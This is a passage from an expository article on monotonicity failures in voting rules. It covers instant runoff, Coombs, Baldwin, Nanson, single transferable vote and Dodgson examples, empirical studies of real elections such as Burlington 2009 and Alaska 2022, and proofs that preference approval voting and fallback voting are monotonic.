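| | Points of a | Points of b | Points of c | Drops out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14 + 11t | 12 + 13t | 11 + 13t | c | a beats b, 22 to 15 |
| After | 17 + 11t | 9 + 13t | 11 + 13t | b | c beats a, 20 to 17 |

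Before the change, c is one point behind b and at least one point behind a, for every t. Afterwards, b is two points behind c and further behind a. If the six voters change their ballots one at a time, one of these changes must be the first to stop a from winning, and that single change violates monotonicity.

The example extends to any number of additional candidates if they appear at the bottom of every ballot in the same order. They have the lowest totals and drop out first, and the contest among a, b and c then proceeds as above.

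The failures come from repeated elimination, because all positional scoring rules are monotonic if the highest total wins, as *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes. The web page *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems* reproduces Smith's proof and an argument by Sylvain Durand (2001) that applies to base rules of any kind. Durand uses a strict form of monotonicity, which requires any winner who moves up to become the sole winner.

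Durand's argument uses the ballots b a c and a c b. Under a strictly monotonic rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, c cannot win, because both voters prefer a. If b were among the winners, raising it past c on the second ballot would make it the sole winner, but the ballots would then be b a c and a b c, which are symmetric between a and b. So a wins alone. Suppose the same rule is instead used to rank the three candidates and remove the lowest. The ballots b a c and c a b are symmetric between b and c, and moving c below a on the second ballot gives the original pair, so strict monotonicity places c behind b. The rule therefore removes c, and a ties with b at one vote each, although a strictly monotonic rule would make a the sole winner. Repeated elimination thus violates strict monotonicity, but it can sometimes satisfy the ordinary condition, as Nanson's rule shows.

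### Coombs, Baldwin and Nanson

Coombs's rule removes the candidate with the most last places in each round, so raising the winner out of last place can change who is eliminated by putting another candidate there. In Smith's profile c has 13 last places and a and b have 12 each, so c drops out and a wins. If two of the c b a voters raise a past b, b's last places rise to 14. Candidate b now drops out, and c beats a by 20 to 17. The same change would not affect the first round of instant runoff, since nobody's first choice moved.

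Clyde Coombs's own version stops as soon as a candidate has a majority of first places. Many authors drop this provision, which can change the winner. With 26 voters for a b c, 25 for a c b, 25 for b c a and 24 for c b a, Coombs's version elects a at once. Without the provision, a is eliminated first, with 49 last places, and b wins. Both versions fail monotonicity on Smith's profile, because no candidate reaches the 19 first places needed for a majority before the final.

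Baldwin's rule, which removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round, is not monotonic. Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda's elimination and Nanson's rules*, use an example by Fishburn with 20 voters: 8 vote a b c, 5 vote b c a, 5 vote c a b and 2 vote c b a. The scores of a, b and c are 21, 20 and 19, so c is removed and a beats b by 13 to 7. If the last two voters raise a above b, voting c a b, the scores become 23, 18 and 19. Now b is removed and c beats a by 12 to 8. Each voter who raises a above b takes a point from b, which was only one point ahead of c.

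Nanson's rule also uses Borda scores but removes every candidate whose score is at or below the average. It is monotonic with three candidates. Each ballot gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so the average score always equals the number of voters. Raising the winner x increases only x's score, so every rival at or below the average stays there. The winner then faces either the same opponent as before, whom it still beats, or no opponent.

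This proof requires Nanson's rule to remove every candidate at or below the average score. Under some descriptions, including the one in *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011), the rule removes only candidates strictly below the average. In Woodall's fifteen-voter profile, each candidate loses one contest by 8 to 7, and all three tie with 15 points. If one voter with the ballot b a c raises a past b, the scores become 16 for a, 14 for b and 15 for c. Nanson's rule then removes both b and c and elects a. The altered version removes only b, and c beats a by 8 to 7.

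With four candidates the original rule fails too. Felsenthal and Nurmi give a profile of 43 voters:

- 9 voters: a b d c
- 5 voters: a c b d
- 2 voters: a c d b
- 5 voters: b a c d
- 9 voters: b d c a
- 13 voters: c a d b

The scores of a, b, c and d are 84, 65, 67 and 42, with an average of 64.5, so only d drops out. The remaining three then score 50, 37 and 42, with an average of 43, so b and c both drop out and a wins without ever facing c alone. If the five voters who ranked the candidates b a c d raise a to first place, b's first-round score falls to 60, below the average, and b drops out along with d. Candidate a then faces c alone and loses by 22 to 21. Raising a makes a lose because it eliminates b before the second round, where c had fallen below the average with b still in the count.

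Neither Borda elimination rule can violate monotonicity when there is a Condorcet winner. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of its pairwise counts, and more than half of the voters prefer a Condorcet winner in each pairwise comparison, so its score is always above the average. It is therefore never eliminated, and it remains the Condorcet winner if voters raise it. When there is no Condorcet winner, neither rule is better in general. With four or more candidates, Felsenthal and Nurmi find profiles where only Baldwin's rule fails, profiles where only Nanson's does, and profiles where both do.

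### Single transferable vote

The single transferable vote fills several seats from ranked ballots. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus passes to the voters' next choices. When nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those votes also pass to the next choices. With one seat, this is instant runoff, so the single transferable vote also fails monotonicity.

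With more than one seat, monotonicity can mean several things. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017) lists weaker versions alongside the obvious one, that a winner keeps its seat when voters raise it. One requires only that at least one of the original winners keep a seat. Another protects the raised winner only if it passes no other winner on the way up. With a single seat, all these versions amount to ordinary monotonicity, so the single transferable vote, which fails ordinary monotonicity, violates all of them.

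The same failure can occur with more than one seat. Suppose nine voters who rank a new candidate d first join the original seventeen. With 26 ballots and two seats, the usual quota is nine. Candidate d has exactly nine votes and takes the first seat with no surplus, so the other seventeen ballots decide the second. Candidate a wins that seat on the original ballots but loses it to c when the two b a c voters move a up.

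The same process has been proposed for parliaments that exclude parties below a vote threshold. Voters would rank the parties, and the smallest party would be eliminated repeatedly until every remaining party reached the threshold. Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025) show in *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* that this violates monotonicity. A simpler version admits the parties with enough first-place votes and transfers all other votes to them in a single step. It is monotonic because raising a party can only add to its first-place votes.

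### Dodgson's rule

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed in 1876 to elect the candidate who is closest to being a Condorcet winner. Distance is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours on the ballots that would make the candidate one. There are no rounds here, but Felsenthal lists the rule among those that violate monotonicity. Nineteen voters can show why:

- 8 voters: b a c d
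- 5 voters: a c d b
- 4 voters: c d b a
- 2 voters: c a b d

Candidate a beats c and d but loses to b by 7 to 12. It needs three more votes against b, and three swaps are enough because b is directly above a on the first eight ballots. Candidate b beats a and d but loses to c by 8 to 11, so it needs two more votes against c. On every ballot with c above b, another candidate is between them, so each vote takes two swaps and b needs four. Candidate c needs four swaps and d at least ten, so Dodgson's rule elects a.

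If the last two voters raise a past c, their ballots read a c b d. This does not help a against b, and a still needs three swaps. But a is no longer between c and b on these ballots, so b can pass c with one swap on each. Candidate b now needs only two swaps in all and wins.

### Ranked rules that pass

These rules all fail because raising a candidate x can help a rival. It can weaken a second rival that was keeping the first from winning or, under Dodgson's rule, move x out from between the rival and a candidate it needs to overtake on a ballot. Under the following rules, raising x does not help rivals in these ways.

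| Rule | Who wins | Why raising x cannot hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | x can only gain first places, and rivals can only lose them |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points for position | Each rival that x passes loses a point, and x gains one |
| Copeland | The candidate with the most pairwise victories, with a tie counting half | x's own contests can only turn in its favour, and contests among rivals stay the same |
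| Minimax | The candidate whose largest opposing pairwise count is smallest | The counts against x can only fall, and those against rivals can only rise |
| Ranked pairs | The candidate at the top after majorities take effect from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Majorities for x take effect earlier, and majorities against it later |

Ranked pairs is monotonic. If x wins, every majority against x is skipped, because a chain of stronger majorities already leads from x to the candidate preferred by that majority. Raising x moves the first link of this chain earlier in the order in which majorities are considered and leaves the other links where they are. The majority against x becomes weaker or disappears, so the same chain still blocks it. Schulze's method, which also relies on chains of majorities, is monotonic too, though the proof takes more work.

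An elimination procedure can be monotonic if x's position on the ballots cannot affect which opponents it meets. Parliaments often vote between two versions of a bill, match the winner against a third, and so on in a fixed order. Felsenthal lists this procedure as monotonic. Contests among the other versions alone determine x's first opponent, and x must then beat the remaining versions in order. Raising x leaves its opponents the same and improves its chances against each of them.

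### Ballots with tied rankings

Instant runoff voting (IRV) normally requires voters to rank candidates without ties. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, study a version that allows ties, called Approval-IRV. In each round, a ballot gives one full vote to each of its highest-ranked remaining candidates. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and the last one left wins.

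On ballots without ties, Approval-IRV is the same as instant runoff, so it still fails monotonicity in the seventeen-voter example. However, it is *indifference monotonic*, meaning that a winner still wins if a voter who ranked it alone moves it up to tie with the candidates ranked just above it.

The proof follows the order of elimination. Suppose w wins, and some voters then move w up to tie with the candidates just above it. In the first round, every other candidate has the same number of votes as before and w has at least as many, so the candidate who was eliminated first can be eliminated first again. The same candidates then remain, and the same argument applies to each later round until only w is left.

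If the two b a c voters in the seventeen-voter example rank a level with b, a has eight votes, b keeps its six and c has five. Candidate c is eliminated and a wins, as before. The move harms a only when these voters then rank a above b, because b loses their two votes.

Split-IRV divides one vote equally among a ballot's top candidates. The London Mathematical Society and the John Muir Trust, a conservation charity, use a version of it to fill several seats. Raising a candidate to a tie for first place takes part of a vote from the candidate already there, which can change who is eliminated and make the raised candidate lose. Suppose 12 voters rank the candidates a b c, 11 rank them c a b, 8 rank them b c a and 4 rank them b a c. Candidate c drops out first and a wins. If the last four voters instead rank a level with b, then b's total falls from 12 to 10, so b drops out first and c beats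 a by 19 to 16. Under Approval-IRV, b would keep 12 votes and a would still win.

Delemazure and Peters prove that, among rules that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest positional score, Approval-IRV is the only one that agrees with instant runoff on ballots without ties and is indifference monotonic. They build each tied ballot from a strict ranking by moving candidates up to join others, one at a time, and at each step construct profiles that rule out every scoring except a full vote for each top candidate and nothing for the rest. Without the requirement to agree with instant runoff, other rules of this kind are also indifference monotonic, including a version of Baldwin's rule for tied rankings.

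The guarantee is useful to a voter who ranks a favourite x first and a stronger candidate y second. If y wins with this ballot, y also wins if the voter puts x and y together at the top. The guarantee does not cover putting y alone in first place, with x below it.

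## How often does the failure occur in elections?

In 1995 the chief electoral officer for Northern Ireland reported that 22 years of elections by single transferable vote had produced no evidence of non-monotonic results. A year later, another author estimated that a failure would occur less than once a century if the United Kingdom adopted a similar rule for general elections. *Closeness Matters* (Miller 2017) cites both claims and explains that officials would never notice a failure, because detecting one requires comparing the ballots cast with ballots that voters might have cast, and officials count only the ballots cast.

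Researchers count elections that admit a failure, meaning that the winner would have lost if some voters had ranked that candidate higher. McCune and Wilson (2025) note in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* that this is the usual sense in which a monotonicity paradox "occurs". People often confuse three frequencies. The first is the share of randomly generated profiles that admit a failure, which runs from under 1 percent to about 50 percent depending on the model. The second is the share of real elections whose ballots admit one, which is near 2 percent in the largest searches. The third is how often anyone could have foreseen a failure, for which there are arguments and a few cases but no comparable estimate.

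### Random profiles

In the simplest models, a very large number of voters rank all three candidates. Under *impartial culture*, each voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random with equal probability. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg calculated in 1996 that 13 in 288 profiles, or 4.5 percent, admit a failure under this second model. Morton proposed a third model in 2025, in which every split of the first places among the candidates is equally likely, and so is every split of each candidate's supporters between the two possible second choices.

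| Model | A candidate has an outright majority | The winner could lose if raised | A loser could win if lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | almost never | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 56% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Morton's model | 75% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

The figures for impartial culture come from unpublished simulations that Miller cites.

A candidate with more than half of the first places wins at once, and neither kind of change can take that majority away, so a failure never occurs in these elections. Among elections without such a majority, the rates for a raised winner are about 12, 10 and 8 percent, so the models differ mostly in how often three candidates are seriously in contention. Impartial culture is the extreme case, because with millions of voters it gives each candidate almost exactly a third of the first places. The weakest candidate then always has more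 than the quarter that a failure requires, so the 12.2 percent is how often a majority prefers the first candidate eliminated over the eventual winner.

Few real electorates are so evenly divided. Miller also cites a model fitted to actual elections, which puts the rate at about 1 percent.

### Spatial models and close races

In *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, Ornstein and Norman (2013) simulated elections with 1,001 voters and three candidates. Each voter has a position on a plane whose axes represent two issues, and ranks the candidates by their distance from it. The candidates start at random positions and move in small steps whenever this would gain them first-place rankings. Ornstein and Norman ran 5,000 elections for each distribution of voters and each length of campaign.

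With a single cluster of voters, or two camps of equal size, 9 to 12 percent of elections admitted a failure once the campaigns had run long enough. With several camps of different sizes, the rate fell as low as 0.7 percent. With two camps, one 1.5 times the size of the other, it reached about 50 percent.

That last figure comes about because two candidates settle in the larger camp, which holds 60 percent of the voters, and take about 30 percent each, while the third candidate takes 40. One of the two is eliminated and the other wins. A failure is possible if a majority prefers the eliminated candidate to the winner, which happens about half the time because the two hold nearly the same position. Cycles appeared in at most 0.4 percent of the simulated elections, so nearly all the failures arise because instant runoff has eliminated the Condorcet winner.

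Miller measured the effect of closeness with three samples of 256,000 random profiles that ranged from mostly close to mostly lopsided. The overall failure rates differed, but they were almost the same among profiles in which the weakest candidate had the same share of first places. As that share passed 25 percent, raising the winner could make that candidate lose in 10 to 15 percent of profiles, and near a three-way tie it could do so in about 45 percent. The rate in the closest contests was above 50 percent when Miller also counted profiles in which a loser could win by being lowered.

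Miller then applied the same test to 2,642 English constituency contests from the general elections of 1992 to 2010. These used plurality voting, so Miller estimated second choices from surveys. A failure of either kind was possible in only 1 to 2 percent of the contests, because 60 percent had a majority winner and in 95 percent the weakest of the three parties had less than a quarter of the vote. In the few closest races, the rate was again around half.

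The low English rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a country that has long used instant runoff. Supporters of instant runoff hope it will encourage third candidates, and Miller notes that this would produce more of the races in which failures are common. Nagel (2013), in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman*, expects most elections to keep only two serious candidates, but concedes that instant runoff might make three-way races more frequent.

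### Searches of real ballots

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected the ballots of 182 American elections in which nobody had a majority in the first round. In three of them (1.6 percent), the winner could have lost if some voters had ranked that candidate higher. These were Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, a 2021 Minneapolis city council election and Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House. The Minneapolis election also had a loser who could have won if some voters had ranked that candidate lower, as did a 2020 election to San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. A later version of the count includes a 2022 Oakland school board election with both kinds of failure, which brings the rate of the first kind to 2.2 percent.

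In Minneapolis, a small change to the ballots would have changed the winner. With three candidates left, Gordon was eliminated and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Worlobah would have lost if 456 voters who ranked Arab first and Worlobah second had moved Worlobah up to first, because Arab would have been eliminated and Gordon would have beaten Worlobah. Arab would have won if 80 voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had swapped the two, because Worlobah would have been eliminated and Arab would have beaten Gordon.

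Rates like these depend heavily on which elections are counted. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, describe an earlier search of elections in San Francisco, Alameda County and Burlington. The search found one failure, in Burlington. That is a rate of 0.7 percent among all 135 elections, 2.7 percent among the 37 that went past the first round, or 7.7 percent among the 13 competitive three-candidate races. Similarly, the 182 American elections leave out at least 100 that ended in the first round, and including these would reduce the rate from 1.6 percent to about 1.1 percent.

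The largest search, by McCune and Graham-Squire, covers 1,079 Scottish local elections held by single transferable vote from 2012 to 2022, all but 30 of them for more than one seat. They found 23 elections (2.1 percent) in which a winner would have lost the seat if some voters had ranked that winner higher. In 17 elections, a loser could have won a seat if some voters had ranked that candidate lower.

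Some of the Scottish failures are caused by transfers of surplus votes, which happen only when there is more than one seat to fill. In an Aberdeenshire ward in 2017, Morgan was the only one of five candidates not to win a seat. If 17 of Morgan's voters had put Davidson first instead, Davidson would have reached the quota in the first round and would not have received any surplus votes from Owen, who had far more than the quota. More of that surplus would have gone to Morgan, who would have won a seat.

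Failures are also more likely in close multi-seat races. In 43 of the multi-seat elections, three candidates, including an eventual winner and a loser, were within 5 percent of one another at some stage. Thirteen of these 43 admitted a monotonicity failure or one of two related anomalies the study looked for. McCune and Graham-Squire also cite a study that concluded that about 20 percent of France's two-round presidential elections had probably admitted a failure.

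*BallotRank* (2026) looks for Condorcet winners, not monotonicity failures, in a larger collection of ballots from 538 American, 1,070 Scottish and 328 Australian elections. Two of the American elections, 14 of the Scottish and none of the Australian had no Condorcet winner. Because cycles are so rare, most failures must come from contests in which a Condorcet winner is eliminated early. The 182 American elections fit this pattern. The winner was not a Condorcet winner in three of them, the same three in which the winner could have lost if raised on some ballots.

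### Burlington, 2009

The last three candidates for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, were Kiss (the Progressive incumbent), Montroll (a Democrat) and Wright (a Republican). The table sorts the ballots by first and second choice.

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
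| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll dropped out, and Kiss beat Wright 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll was the Condorcet winner, beating Kiss 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright 4,597 to 3,668 head to head.

Suppose that 750 of Wright's voters had raised Kiss to first place, 300 of them from those who ranked Kiss second and 450 from those who listed only Wright. Wright would have had 2,547 first-place votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and would have been eliminated. Of Wright's remaining votes, 1,513 would have gone to Montroll and only 195 to Kiss. Montroll would have won by 4,067 to 3,927.

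The change is large, since more than a fifth of Wright's supporters would have had to move to the candidate politically furthest from Wright. Even so, the city repealed instant runoff after this election and adopted plurality voting with a separate runoff. Miller remarks that this system has the same problem but makes it harder to see.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held a special election in August 2022 to fill its only seat in the US House. The candidates were Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Begich and Palin. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) reconstructs the ballots as follows.

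| First choice | Peltola second | Begich second | Palin second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | – | 47,407 | 4,645 | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Begich | 15,467 | – | 27,053 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 3,652 | 34,049 | – | 21,272 | 58,973 |

Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Here too the first candidate eliminated was the Condorcet winner, since voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

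If 6,000 of the voters who listed only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have had 52,973 first places and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451, so the extra first places would have made Peltola lose.

Begich wins if between 5,164 and 8,407 of these voters switch. If fewer switch, Palin does not fall behind Begich, and if more switch, Begich no longer beats Peltola.

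### Could anyone have known?

Nagel distinguishes failures that nobody ever detects, failures discovered after the election, and failures that polls reveal beforehand. Analysts found the Burlington and Alaska failures after the elections, by studying the ballots. Nagel also argues that voters who exploited such a failure would usually do no harm, because they would be electing the Condorcet winner.

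The Alaska election suggests that exploiting a monotonicity failure is difficult even with perfect information. The voters with a clear motive were the 34,049 who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last. They could not have elected Begich by moving Peltola to first. Each changed ballot would have moved one vote from Begich to Peltola in the count between those two, so Begich's lead of 8,408 would have disappeared after 4,204 changes, before the 5,164 needed to eliminate Palin. It would have been simpler for 2,582 of them to elect Begich by ranking Begich first.

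The same three candidates stood again in November, with one minor rival, and Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as evidence that voters do not respond strategically even when a recent election shows them how others are likely to vote. They conclude that monotonicity paradoxes "become offensive only in hindsight".

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, reply that the worry should be accidental failures rather than strategy, since debates, endorsements and advertisements change votes all the time and any of these could cause a failure. For example, 6,000 voters who had ranked Peltola above Palin may have decided in the last week of the Alaskan campaign to vote for Palin alone. Peltola would then have won because she lost support, and nobody could tell this from the ballots.

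This is a fair objection, but the searches limit how often such an accident can happen. Undoing such a change would make Peltola lose, so the final ballots would admit a failure. These accidents can therefore happen only in elections that a complete search would flag. So far, searches have flagged five of the 182 American elections without a first-round majority, or 2.7 percent, counting both kinds of failure. The actual rate of accidents must be lower, because the right voters have to change their minds in the right numbers.

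### What the searches can miss

The searches may not be complete. Researchers have exact conditions only for three candidates and complete rankings, so in other elections a program has to look for suitable ballots to change. The main program in the Scottish study works through these steps:

1. It runs the original count and notes the order in which candidates drop out.
2. It picks a winner and a rival, and looks at the ballots that rank the rival first. It raises the winner to the top of enough of them to make the rival drop out next, unless this would first take the winner past the quota.
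3. It runs the count again and reports a failure if the winner now loses.
4. It repeats this for every such pair, and again at each later stage of the count.

McCune and Graham-Squire checked every reported case by hand, so the failures they found are real. A second program, which altered ballots one at a time, found no more cases in which moving the winner up ballots made that candidate lose. The researchers believe they found all or nearly all of the failures but cannot guarantee it.

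Burlington shows why it is difficult to choose which ballots to change. At least 744 of Wright's voters have to put Kiss first before Wright is eliminated. If all 744 listed only Wright, Kiss gains 744 votes against Montroll and wins by 4,221 to 4,067. If they all ranked Montroll second, Kiss wins by more. Only 495 of Wright's voters ranked Kiss second, too few to eliminate Wright. A program that tried one group at a time would miss the failure, although changing ballots from a mixture of groups makes Kiss lose.

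Truncated ballots, which leave out some candidates, complicate what counts as raising or lowering a candidate. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) reports that about 14 percent of nearly 5.5 million Scottish ballots rank a single candidate and only 13 percent are complete. McCune and Graham-Squire, like Woodall, place omitted candidates below the listed ones. They treat the omitted candidates as tied, so adding the winner at the top of a ballot that omitted it counts as raising it. Lowering the only candidate listed on a ballot requires putting another candidate first, which also moves that other candidate above the remaining omitted ones. Eight of the 17 Scottish cases in which a lowered loser wins depend on changes of this kind and fall outside the strict definition. McCune and Graham-Squire suspect that truncation makes failures rarer, but its exact effect is unknown.

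In 72 of the 182 American elections, the ballot did not have room to rank every candidate, so some voters had to truncate their rankings. The records may therefore lack the preferences needed to tell whether a failure was possible.

There are no comparable data for ballots with an approval line, since these collections record only rankings. Treating every listed candidate as approved would be unreliable, because a voter limited to three names may approve of five candidates, and a voter who ranks all of them may approve of only one. A proof or a counterexample can settle whether a failure is possible for rules that use both approvals and rankings, but these ballots cannot show how often it would happen.

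## Are the rules that start from majority approval monotonic?

Some rules for ballots with an approval line first find the candidates whom a majority approves, then use the rankings to choose among them. Preference approval voting, fallback voting, and the procedures that some Swiss cantons use for referendums with several proposals all work this way. These rules are monotonic, although rules that work in stages, such as instant runoff, often are not. Preference approval voting and the Swiss procedures are monotonic only because raising a candidate, as defined earlier, leaves every rival on the same side of the approval line.

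### Preference approval voting

Voters rank all the candidates and draw an approval line. A candidate is majority-approved if more than half of the voters approve it. Brams and Sanver then determine the winner as follows:

1. If no candidate is majority-approved, or only one is, the candidate with the most approvals wins.
2. If two or more candidates are majority-approved, the rest drop out of consideration.
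   - If one of those left beats each of the others by a majority, it wins.
   - If there is no such candidate because the majorities form a cycle, the most approved candidate in the cycle wins.

The eight-voter profile from the first section shows that "in the cycle" means in the top cycle. All four candidates are majority-approved there, and all eight voters approve c, but Brams and Sanver elect a, the most approved member of the top cycle of a, b and d. Sanver words the rule in terms of the top cycle among the majority-approved candidates, as do Camps and colleagues. A candidate who beats all the others is a top cycle of one, so the second step is always to elect the most approved member of the top cycle.

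### Fallback voting

Under fallback voting, voters rank only the candidates they approve, and leaving a candidate out counts as disapproval. The count goes down the ballots level by level:

1. At level 1, each ballot counts for its first choice. A candidate with a majority wins.
2. If nobody has one, each ballot counts at level 2 for both its first and its second choice. If one candidate now has a majority, it wins, and if several do, the one with the highest count wins.
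3. The count continues in the same way, one level at a time, until some candidate has a majority. A ballot with no approved candidates left adds nothing more.
4. If every ballot runs out before anyone has a majority, the most approved candidate wins.

The idea is much older than the name. Camps and colleagues find it in Condorcet's writings of 1789 and 1793, and note that ballroom dancing competitions have combined judges' rankings in a similar way since the late 1940s. According to Sanver, James W. Bucklin introduced it in Grand Junction, Colorado, which used it from 1909 to 1922. In the version that Camps and colleagues describe, the default option, such as the status quo, wins if nobody reaches a majority.

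### One profile, three winners

Brams and Sanver's Example 9 has nine voters, so a majority is five:

- 4 voters: a b c | d
- 3 voters: b c | a d
- 2 voters: d a c | b

The counts at each level of fallback voting are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Level 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Level 3 (all approvals) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

Approval voting elects c, whom all nine voters approve. Fallback voting stops at level 2, where a and b both have a majority, and elects b by 7 to 6 before c can overtake them. Preference approval voting compares a, b and c, the three majority-approved candidates, and elects a, who beats both b and c by 6 to 3.

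Brams and Sanver regard c as a lukewarm choice because nobody ranks it first. The rules use different parts of the same ballots, so each needs its own proof of monotonicity.

### The Swiss procedures

Swiss voters sometimes decide on competing proposals in one referendum. The government may answer a popular initiative with a counter-proposal, and in a few cantons groups of voters may put forward alternatives to a government bill. Camps and colleagues describe the usual procedure for two proposals, which Christoph Haab put forward in 1976 and Switzerland adopted at the federal level in 1987. Voters answer yes or no to each proposal and also say which of the two they prefer. A proposal passes if it has more yes than no votes. If both pass, the one that more voters prefer takes effect. If only one passes, it takes effect even if more voters prefer the other, as happened in Bern in 2004. If neither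 passes, the status quo remains.

With three or more proposals, several may pass and the preferences among them may form a cycle. The cantons of Bern and Nidwalden then apply the Copeland rule to the proposals that passed, so the one that wins the most pairwise comparisons takes effect. Bern breaks ties by adding up the votes that each proposal received in its comparisons with all the others, and Nidwalden by taking the proposal with the largest surplus of yes votes over no votes. Bern's ballot asks about each pair of proposals separately, while Nidwalden's asks voters to rank them.

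Preference approval voting is close to the Nidwalden procedure. If exactly three proposals pass and form a cycle, each wins one comparison, and Nidwalden adopts the one with the largest surplus. On complete ballots, this is also the most approved proposal, so the two rules agree. They differ most clearly when nothing has majority support, since Nidwalden then keeps the status quo while preference approval voting still elects a candidate.

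### What Brams and Sanver prove

Brams and Sanver state that preference approval voting and fallback voting are approval-monotonic (Proposition 10) and rank-monotonic (Proposition 11). Together, these two properties imply monotonicity on ballots without tied rankings.

Each proof is a short paragraph that goes through the steps of the rule and notes how the change helps the candidate. Under preference approval voting, an extra approval helps a candidate become majority-approved or be the most approved candidate in the cycle. A higher rank helps it beat the other majority-approved candidates or be in the cycle. Under fallback voting, a higher rank helps a candidate reach a majority at an earlier level or have the largest majority at the same level.

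These points are true, but they are only a sketch of a proof. The same kind of reasoning fails for instant runoff, where a higher rank helps a candidate survive each elimination and win the final, but raising the candidate can also change which opponent it meets. A proof for preference approval voting has to show that raising the winner cannot, for example, bring a more approved rival into the cycle or push the winner out of it.

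Later work does not fill the gap. Sanver leaves the proof to the reader. Camps and colleagues refer to Brams and Sanver for the main argument and to a later article for tied majorities. Kamwa (2023) restates both properties without a new proof in *On two voting systems that combine approval and preferences*, and says that hardly anyone has studied the two rules since they appeared.

### The proof for preference approval voting

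Suppose x wins and some voters raise it. No rival's approvals change, and x's approvals can only increase. So the set of majority-approved rivals stays the same, and x can gain majority approval but not lose it. There are three cases.

- **Nobody was majority-approved.** Candidate x had the most approvals, and it still does. If it now has a majority, it is the only candidate with one, and it wins.
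- **Only x was majority-approved.** This is still so, and x wins.
- **Candidate x and at least one rival were majority-approved.** The same candidates are majority-approved after the raise, and the most approved member of their top cycle wins.

In the third case, we must show that the new top cycle, T′, still contains x and has no members outside the old top cycle, T. Since x won, it belongs to T. Raising x can change its own contests only in its favour and does not affect contests between other candidates.

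*Nobody joins.* Before the raise, every member of T beat every majority-approved candidate outside T. This still holds afterwards, because x still beats everyone it beat before and the other contests are the same. If two groups each have members who beat everyone outside their group, one group must contain the other. Otherwise, some p would be only in the first group and some q only in the second, and p and q would have to beat each other, which is impossible. T is such a group after the raise, and T′ is the smallest one, so T′ lies inside T.

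*Candidate x stays.* Suppose x were not in T′. Every member of T′ would then beat x after the raise, and so must have beaten x before it, when x was lower on some ballots. The raise does not change contests between other candidates, so every member of T′ also beat everyone else outside T′ before the raise. But T′ lies inside T and does not contain x, so it is smaller than T. This is impossible, because T was the smallest such group before the raise.

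The rest of the argument is the same as for approval voting. Before the change, x had at least as many approvals as anyone else in T. Its approvals have not fallen, and its rivals in T′ were all in T and have the same approvals as before, so x wins.

Raising a candidate can remove others from the top cycle. In the eight-voter profile, the top cycle consisted of a, b and d, but after two voters raised a to second place, it contained only a. In a larger cycle, a rival may drop out because it no longer beats x and that victory was all that kept it in.

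The proof depends on using the top cycle rather than just any cycle. Suppose three voters approve all six candidates and rank them a b d x y z, b d a y z x, and d a b z x y. The candidates a, b and d form one cycle and x, y and z form another, although all three voters rank a, b and d above x, y and z. If the most approved candidates in any cycle won, all six would tie. When the second voter moves x up past z, x beats both y and z, so it is no longer in a cycle and stops winning. Under the actual rule, a, b and d tie before and after the change.

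The proof doesn't depend on the majority being more than half of the voters. Sanver also counts exactly half as enough, and a fixed threshold of two thirds would work too.

### The proof for fallback voting

Kamwa has a convenient notation for the counts. Let Sₖ(x) be the number of voters who approve x and rank it among their first k candidates. When a voter moves x up one step, one of three things happens:

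- Candidate x crosses the approval line and becomes the last approved candidate on the ballot, at rank r. Then Sₖ(x) rises by one for every k from r onwards, and no rival's count changes.
- Candidate x passes an approved rival y and moves from rank r + 1 to rank r. Then Sᵣ(x) rises by one, Sᵣ(y) falls by one, and no other count changes.
- Candidate x passes a disapproved rival, and no count changes.

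So raising x never lowers x's count or increases a rival's count at any level. If S′ denotes the counts after the raise, then S′ₖ(x) ≥ Sₖ(x) and S′ₖ(y) ≤ Sₖ(y) for every rival y and every level k.

Suppose x won at level k. No candidate had a majority at any earlier level, and the rivals still have none there. If x now has a majority at an earlier level, it is the only candidate with one and wins at that point. Otherwise the count reaches level k, where x still has a majority and

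S′ₖ(x) ≥ Sₖ(x) ≥ Sₖ(y) ≥ S′ₖ(y),

so no rival has a higher count. If x won because every ballot ran out before anyone had a majority, then either x now reaches a majority, which no rival can do, or it still has the most approvals.

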